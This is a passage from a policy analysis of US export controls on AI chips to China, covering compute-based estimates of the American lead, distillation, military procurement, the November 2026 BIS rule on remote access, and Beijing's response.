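Chan told the committee that American policy had put China's chip programme "into high gear", first by cutting Huawei off from TSMC and blocking EUV sales, and then through the 2022 and 2023 rules. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) argues that the programme would have gone ahead anyway. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and its policy of self-reliance is older than the chip rules.

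Feith is right about the policy, since Beijing's chip fund dates from 2014. But a government's plans matter less if its companies prefer to buy abroad, and Chinese AI companies overwhelmingly did so while Nvidia could sell them its best chips. The controls led buyers who would have ignored Huawei to test its chips, report faults and adapt their software. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for some of the training of its V4 model, though it is unclear how much.

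The result for memory is similar but less certain. Huawei used Samsung's HBM while it could, and CXMT scaled up its own production only after the December 2024 controls. But the AI boom gave every memory maker a reason to produce HBM, so CXMT would probably have entered the market without the controls, perhaps later and with fewer guaranteed customers.

The controls on chipmaking machines limited how many good chips Chinese factories could make. SMIC would very likely have been using EUV machines for years if the Dutch government had allowed the sale in 2019. Instead, Chan reports, it is testing China's first immersion lithography machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV prototype that is probably years from commercial use. Without the machine controls, China would have had better chips and relied more on foreign suppliers to make them. The chip controls, by contrast, increased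 demand for Chinese products, so export controls as a whole did not have a single effect on self-sufficiency.

Statistical evidence is thin. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers copied public code for language models to modify it, in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. Around major American policy announcements, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that use less compute. These are correlations from years when interest in language models was growing everywhere, and they concern software rather than chip production.

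Washington's decision to allow H20 and H200 sales is another partial test of whether the controls alone were driving Chinese buyers to Huawei. If they were, relaxing them should have sent those buyers back to Nvidia. Many wanted to go back, but Beijing stopped them. This suggests that selling more chips in 2026 could not undo the push for self-sufficiency. It does not show what Beijing would have done without the controls, because by the time Washington relaxed them, Beijing had learned how easily Chinese companies could lose their suppliers.

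### Converting compute into a lead in months

A shortage of chips matters to the contest mainly through the models that China can train and run. The Institute for Progress has estimated how far the shortage should set those models back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the reasoning:

1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.
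2. Judging by how models have improved with compute in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
3. Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
4. That leaves an American lead of about 6.5 months.

Each doubling of compute buys roughly the same amount of progress. Sixteen is four doublings, so one doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

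lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio of American to Chinese compute)

Distillation is then worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The same formula gives rough answers for other ratios. The third row below assumes that Chinese laboratories get 46 per cent of their compute from smuggled and rented chips, the same share as China as a whole. The last row uses 80,000 Hours' figure for how much more AI computing power the United States produces than China.

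| Situation | Ratio of compute | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories have four times as much compute | 4 | 6.5 months | None |
| Institute for Progress estimate | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| China loses smuggled and rented chips | 30 | 16 months | 9 months |
| China has only the chips it makes | 50 | 18 months | 12 months |

If the formula is right, taking away nearly half of China's compute would lengthen the American lead by only about three months, while ending distillation would add more than six. Anthropic, which sells models that Chinese companies distil and so has a stake in the question, has argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off both distillation and the ways around the chip controls. Under the formula, a 12-month lead looks attainable, but a 24-month lead without distillation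 would require the United States to have about 170 times as much compute as China.

The estimate that a laboratory with a sixteenth of the compute would be only 13 months behind depends on the effective computing power behind the best models growing about thirteenfold a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so cheaper chips and better methods would have to contribute another three- or fourfold. If effective computing power grew more slowly, a laboratory with the same share of compute would be more than 13 months behind.

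The controls are also only part of the reason for the 16-fold advantage. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If Chinese laboratories could have afforded twice as much compute without the controls as they have now, the American lead would have been 3.25 months shorter. The controls would then account for only those 3.25 months of the lead.

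### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In these techniques, a model attempts hard problems repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. A company that copies the successful answers avoids the cost of the failed attempts. Anthropic said in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Beijing has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation, and Moonshot, one of the accused companies, attributes its gains to its own model design.

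The 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation is the weakest number in its estimate. ChinaTalk says the institute calibrated it on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments. In one of these, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. A Chinese model that is already close to the American frontier may gain less than a small model copying a much larger one. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, because distillation brings large gains where a laboratory lacks its own training methods but serves as routine data processing elsewhere.

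In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese laboratories also gain from following the Americans in other ways. They can read about techniques that have already worked, and buy training data a few months after American laboratories did for perhaps a tenth of the price. If these gains also shorten the American lead, they complicate the institute's subtraction, because distillation must then be worth less than 6.5 months or the compute advantage more than 13. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for even a tenfold difference in compute, which favours the view that copying outputs matters a good deal.

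American companies have begun making distillation harder, which will help test the estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation is worth half the lead, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year. But a model that writes software still has to show users its code and the steps it takes, and Chinese laboratories can check that code by running it. Some laboratories may also manage without distillation. ByteDance's founder reportedly banned distilling other companies' models because it could close the gap but never produce a lead, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

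### How far behind the newest Chinese models are

Most measurements of recent models are close to the predicted 6.5 months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the same model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

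The newest comparison is less favourable to China. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the gap could grow to nine months. A recent change in the index's methods lowered Chinese scores somewhat, so part of the difference may not reflect a change in the models.

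Stanford's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The percentage compares ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. On the usual chess-style scale, a 39-point difference means the American model would win about 56 per cent of votes between the two. People voting on everyday questions may see little difference between models that differ greatly at long or specialised tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly equalled the best American models in mathematics but was well behind in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning.

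These measurements fit the institute's estimate but don't prove the reasoning behind it, because a compute lead of 10 months, reduced by 3.5 months through distillation, would produce the same gap. ChinaTalk estimates that the real lead is about two months longer than the measured gap, because American laboratories often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

Most of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time Chinese laboratories will need to match today's best American model. If their supply of compute or of outputs from American models shrinks, they could be seven months behind by this measure and still need a year to match that model.

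The chip shortage also limits how many people can use a finished Chinese model. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, users complained that it was slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Publishing a model's parameters partly avoids this limit, since companies in other countries can then run the model on their own chips.

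### What Chinese military institutions need

The official purpose of the October 2022 rules was to limit military uses of advanced computing, but little public evidence shows how many restricted chips reach Chinese forces. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a paper by the Washington research group C4ADS, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no licence to sell Nvidia products handled many of the sales.

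The military connections in its examples are mostly indirect. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. It has also supplied a ship design institute that belongs to a state defence manufacturer. A state telecoms institute bought four A100s to manage communications. These purchases show that restricted chips were available to institutions with defence ties, but not that the armed forces used them. Feith cites a stronger case from Reuters, which reported that Supermicro's buyers included two universities close to the Chinese military and already on the Entity List. C4ADS's total is a minimum, since secret purchases would not appear in public contracts.

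Even 56 chips are enough for some military work. For example, an institute might adapt a published model with 7 billion parameters to sort intercepted messages, using 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one server with eight A100s, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, would finish in about two days. Two servers with eight H100s each could run a model as large as DeepSeek's V3. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) makes a similar argument about factories: because open models take less compute to deploy, controls on training may not stop China from gaining an industrial advantage.

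Training a leading model from scratch takes much more compute. At the speed DeepSeek reported, 56 H800s would need more than five and a half years to train V3. An armed force would also need a great deal of compute to run thousands of AI agents searching for software flaws, or to analyse continuous video from many sensors.

The controls therefore impose almost no cost on small military projects. If they doubled the price of the 56 chips, they added less than $1 million. They also cannot keep these projects from getting chips, because a few servers are easy to hide among the hundreds of thousands of restricted chips that smugglers have probably brought into China. For larger projects, Beijing can supply its forces with Huawei's chips first, leaving civilian companies with the shortage. The military would run short only if its needs grew to a large part of the national supply.

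Chinese forces do not need to train a leading model, since they can download the ones that Chinese companies publish. They can also train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that researchers linked to the armed forces and defence industry wrote much of the Chinese work on how to distil models undetected. The controls therefore hurt the Chinese military mainly by delaying the country's models as a whole.

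How much that delay matters depends on the task. A system that identifies ships in satellite images may stay in service for many years, and getting it seven months later would seldom change the military balance. In cybersecurity, a few months can matter more. If an American model finds flaws that no Chinese model can yet find, companies have a chance to repair them before a Chinese model catches up. The United States gains from that lead only if companies finish the repairs in time.

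## November and December 2026: the rule on rented chips and the threat of retaliation

On 16 November 2026, while the truce over minerals was still in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not import. The rule took effect three days later and applied to roughly a fifth of the compute available to China.

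### How the rule came about

The Commerce Department had long been considering such a rule, and critics accused Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, of stalling action against smuggling. In the second week of November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The same week, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an alleged affair with a woman linked to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips. American intelligence officials suspected her of spying for China, according to *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026).

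Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The law firm WilmerHale took this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said the Huang affair had made the government much more willing to act. That willingness may not last. ChinaTalk reported that Nvidia's board, under pressure from President Trump, reinstated Huang a week after the rule came out.

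### What needs a licence

Under the rule's main provision, a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will give certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case and has not said what it will take into account.

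Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions that make the limit harder to avoid:

- Data centres that are networked to share work count as one, so an operator cannot divide a large cluster among several buildings.
- The rule covers changes of use. If a data centre in Johor has only Malaysian customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, it needs a licence then, even if someone else originally imported the chips.
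- Building an American chip into a foreign server does not free it from the rule, however small its share of the server's value.

The rule also covers Chinese customers who rent through an intermediary. A chip seller therefore has to ask the data centre buying its chips who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

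Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", a threat to cut off their supply of new chips. BIS cannot switch off the chips already in Johor, but an operator that loses access to Nvidia's next generation will find it hard to compete. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

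A second provision targets smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Chris McGuire, the former US official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the four Asian countries had ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth in the world for AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. Brazil was building large data centres for ByteDance and others. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month.

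The third provision concerns chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. Until November, manufacturers and packaging companies could themselves clear some chips for Chinese designers without a licence. The new rule removes most of the ways they could do this. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

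### Why the limit is both 750 chips and 330

Press reports have put the limit at about 750 chips and at about 330. Both are right, because the rule limits total computing power and newer chips have more of it. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit of 12 million equals about 758 of them. The Vanguard USA (2026) gives TechCrunch's rounded figure of 750. Nvidia's B200, a newer Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, and the limit equals about 333 of them.

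| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | About 54,000 | About 220 |

The B300 scores higher because it performs 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones, and BIS uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP.

A Chinese laboratory can still rent enough compute without a licence to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was near the frontier at the end of 2024, but leading models now take much more. DeepSeek trained V3 in two months on 2,048 H800s, which had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. At the speed DeepSeek reported, 758 H100s, which are within the limit, would take about five months.

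### Gaps in the rule

The rule's largest gap is inside the United States. It restricts the movement and use of chips abroad, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting a large cluster in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Washington would lose less from rentals in Virginia than from rentals in Johor, because American authorities could see more of what the tenants were doing and cut them off more easily. But Chinese laboratories would still have the compute that the rule was meant to take away.

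The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that a user sees. This matters because DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, gets most of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The exemption covers compute used to rank, filter or suggest content, but not compute used to generate it. The same chips can do both, and a data centre operator may not know which its tenant is doing. McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exemption would create a very large loophole.

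Chinese companies could also rent compute in other countries. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease it in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The limit on rented compute applies there too, but unlike shipments to Malaysia, shipments to these countries do not all need a licence, so BIS is less likely to learn who the tenants are. BIS can add countries to the list of five, and it has threatened any country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules.

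### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS may lack the legal power to regulate rented compute. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it this power, apparently believing it needed new legislation. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department considered a similar measure in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it had no authority.

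BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies on a large scale was already illegal. Its October 2023 rule restricted chips sent to other countries "for an entity" based in China, and BIS reads those words as covering chips whose computing power a Chinese company rents. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this reading does not appear in the 2023 rule, and that data centres spread across Southeast Asia on the understanding that renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position contestable.

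The claim gives BIS more leverage even if a court would reject it. An operator that might be liable for three years of past business has a reason to cooperate, and few operators would risk their supply of Nvidia chips to challenge the claim in court. But foreign companies can also infer that Washington may later declare illegal what it now appears to allow, which gives them a reason to prefer a supplier outside Washington's reach when one exists.

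### How many months the rule buys

ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could add about six months to the American lead in compute, meaning that Chinese companies could reach a given amount of compute about six months later than they would have without the rule. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because developers need large clusters to train leading models. Rented chips make up about a third of Chinese companies' compute in clusters of that size.

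The delay depends mostly on what share of rented compute the rule stops. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional ten percentage points adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. A six-month delay therefore implies that the rule stops somewhat more than half of rented compute. If BIS approves many licences, reads the recommender exemption broadly or fails to catch intermediaries, the rule might stop only a fifth, and the delay would be about two months. Uncertainty about this share accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

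Six months of compute is worth much less than six months in the quality of models. If the rule stops 55 per cent of the third that Chinese laboratories rent, they lose about 18 per cent of their compute for leading models, and the American advantage in compute grows by a factor of 1.22. By the Institute for Progress's reasoning, each doubling of that advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead in models, so the rule would add about one month. Even stopping all rented compute would add only about two.

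The two results differ because they measure recovery in different ways. The institute forecasts that China's total compute will take about 13 months to double, so replacing 18 per cent of it would take nearly four months. ChinaTalk finds a longer delay because it looks ahead to 2028, by which time Chinese companies had planned to rent much more. SemiAnalysis had expected the largest of them to double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. Models also improve through better methods, which the rule does not affect, so a laboratory catches up in model quality before it replaces the missing chips. ChinaTalk itself expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute.

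The average may understate the loss to the laboratories that depend most on renting. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them. According to Fedasiuk, the White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, an earlier version of China's best model, on Blackwell servers in Thailand.

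### Effects by early December

Chinese companies soon reported trouble. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the company's shortage of compute could worsen over the next two years. Alibaba will train more of its Qwen models on chips it designs itself. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

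Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was behind schedule, and one source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule is very unlikely to have caused the delay up to that point, since it had been in force for only a week and existing data centres had 90 days to comply. American companies had also begun to block distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the blocking to affect smaller updates first, because laboratories use distillation late in training. Losing rented compute should matter more for entirely new models, whose first stage of training needs the largest clusters.

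Small companies will probably lose the most. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, they get the best Chinese chips first, and they have profitable businesses to pay for both. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu lose money and have to keep releasing models to attract investors. Ivan Su of the research firm Morningstar called stalling "an existential risk" for them. The rule could therefore do more to reduce the number of Chinese laboratories than to hold back the strongest ones.

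Suppliers also acted before BIS had ruled on any licence. In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle called off a deal under which Tencent was reportedly to rent 100,000 chips for five years, according to ChinaTalk. At $4 an hour, the price of renting an H200 at the end of 2025, the lease would have been worth $17.5 billion, though customers who commit for years usually pay much less. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, but the agency's licensing has become very slow, and a phone maker that misses a product launch cannot recover the lost sales. The rule may thus impose costs even on Chinese companies that have little to do with leading AI models.

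### Malaysia and Singapore

Countries outside the dispute bear much of the cost. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Not all of that was in Southeast Asia, but the region could lose the most. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described investments of more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of that capacity in contracts of five to seven years.

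An operator in Johor can now apply for a licence without knowing how BIS will decide, replace its Chinese tenants, or keep them and risk losing its supply of chips. Replacing the tenants should be possible while compute is scarce worldwide, but it would be hardest for DayOne, which depends heavily on one customer. Existing contracts may not give an operator the right to ask tenants the questions about ownership and use that the rule requires.

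The rule also hurts operators with no Chinese customers. A Malaysian or Singaporean company now needs a licence for each purchase of advanced chips, while an American competitor operating there can import them with only a monthly report. Intentionally or not, the rule gives American cloud companies an advantage in the region. That advantage might be brief, since Trump has also spoken of restricting data centres that American companies run abroad.

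Malaysia has so far chosen to cooperate. Shortly before BIS released the rule, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Those figures would help Washington find missing chips, but would not identify the data centres' tenants. For example, a data centre that imported 50,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 20,000 may not have the other 30,000 on site.

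The United States bears little of the cost as long as American customers will buy any chips that Chinese tenants give up. The sender's yearly cost (S) is low partly because third countries bear much of the cost. Those countries currently have no Chinese supplier that could replace Nvidia. If Huawei could export good chips in quantity, Malaysia would have a stronger reason to resist.

### Enforcement and the bills in Congress

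BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year. It had expected 1,600 from the 2022 chip controls, so it seems to think most operators will drop their large Chinese customers rather than apply. Finding the operators that do neither will be the harder task, since only one of the eight American export-control officers abroad in 2025 was in Southeast Asia.

One officer could visit the most important sites, the three large data centres in Johor. A visit would confirm that the chips are there, but it would not reveal who is using them over the internet. To identify the users, BIS needs contracts, payment records and the names of a tenant's owners, all of which a shell company registered in a third country can conceal.

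Heavy penalties could make up for infrequent inspections. On ChinaTalk's podcast, McGuire and the other speakers discussed whether export controls needed a case like BNP Paribas, the French bank that agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions. Other banks became much more careful afterwards. Washington has imposed no comparable penalty for diverting AI chips, and Huang's return to Nvidia has made observers less sure that it will impose one.

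Congress is considering several bills that would strengthen the controls:

- The **Remote Access Security Act** would give BIS explicit authority over rented compute and so remove the main legal doubt about the November rule. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but the Senate has not.
- The **Chip Security Act** would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. That could reveal a chip that had moved from Malaysia to Shanghai without sending an inspector. It would not help with renting, where the chip stays where it should be and only the user is Chinese.
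- The **MATCH Act** concerns chipmaking machines, and would press allied countries to bring their controls into line with American ones.

In early December, Nanos and colleagues expected more legislation and named the first and third of these bills. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again in the next one.

### China's warning

On 17 November China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two leaders had agreed. The complaint had some basis, because under the unwritten part of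 the Busan truce Washington was to avoid new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. The rule was the broadest new restriction since the truce.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same week but reached no agreement on chips or minerals. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Washington did not withdraw the rule. In 2025, by contrast, it had lifted its restrictions on design software within about five weeks to get magnet shipments restarted.

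By 5 December China had announced no countermeasure aimed specifically at the rule. Its closest move came on 30 November, when it announced that exports of some advanced legged robots would require licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes this as a response to American restrictions on foreign robots, which date from July. The controls cover robots that can run at 20 kilometres an hour or work in extreme heat or cold, along with software and know-how for legged robots in general.

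Robots give China much less leverage than magnets do. Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, but most buyers are researchers and other robot makers, so halting deliveries would not stop any car factories. The controls also hurt Chinese robot makers. Unitree, one of the largest, earns 40 per cent of its revenue abroad, and its shares fell by 8 per cent the next day, according to CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge*. By contrast, restricting rare earths had coincided with a rise in the value of China's exports.

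### Why Beijing has held back

One possible reason is that Beijing does not object to the rule as strongly as it says. ChinaTalk suggests that Xi might not mind it. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers now had "the whole Chinese market", and called this great news for them. Beijing had been limiting imports of the H200 to bring this about. Companies that rented chips in Johor were avoiding Huawei's, as were companies that imported Nvidia's, and the American rule now restrains the renters without hurting Xi politically.

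The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong support this interpretation. Measured by TPP, they equal about half of the compute that Chinese companies rented abroad, so Beijing could make up much of the loss by letting them in. If it keeps them out while Chinese laboratories delay their models, it is putting self-sufficiency in chips ahead of keeping up in AI over the next year or two.

That preference could be a mistake. Chinese factories can't yet replace the rented compute, and CXMT can use only about a fifth of the advanced memory it makes because of manufacturing faults, according to Hindustan Times. Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

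Beijing may also expect to talk Trump into loosening the controls again, a possibility that ChinaTalk's podcast raised. The rule makes loosening easy, because BIS reviews licences case by case and has published no criteria. BIS could approve nearly every application from Johor without changing the rule. Rhodium Group thinks Washington is more likely to take a middle path than to trade its controls for concessions or enforce them firmly.

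A third explanation is timing. Several deadlines fall close together:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump is due to host Xi in Miami |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day to complete chip shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect |
| 29 December 2026 | China's robot controls take effect |
| 10 January 2027 | The truce expires |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments on the BIS rule close |
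| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres need a licence for large Chinese customers |

China has little reason to carry out its strongest threat before the Miami meeting, while it can still trade that threat for something. But it must decide whether to renew the truce more than five weeks before the deadline for the data centres, and probably without knowing how many licences BIS will grant. It could ask for a promise of lenient licensing in return for renewing the truce. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, since BIS normally keeps its licensing decisions confidential.

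Both governments have been adding to their threats. The Trump administration announced plans for 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, a level in line with its earlier agreement with Beijing, and warned that it could double them if talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. On 30 November American agencies warned companies that Beijing was trying to keep them from finding suppliers outside China. MOFCOM replied the next day with a list of grievances that included the chip rule, more than 20 measures by the American telecoms regulator since the Busan meeting, and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). China is also expected to restrict exports of some AI and biotechnology products soon.

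The rule tests whether the threat of losing Chinese minerals can still deter new American controls. The threat did not stop Washington from issuing the rule this time, even though American factories were still short of yttrium and dependent on Chinese magnets. The Nvidia scandal may explain this better than any change in how vulnerable each country is to the other, because the scandal made inaction embarrassing at home. China has held back for less than three weeks, which is too short a time to show that the threat was empty. If China lets the truce lapse in January and magnet shipments stop, American carmakers would be affected within weeks, while the rule would not produce the full delay that ChinaTalk estimates until 2028.
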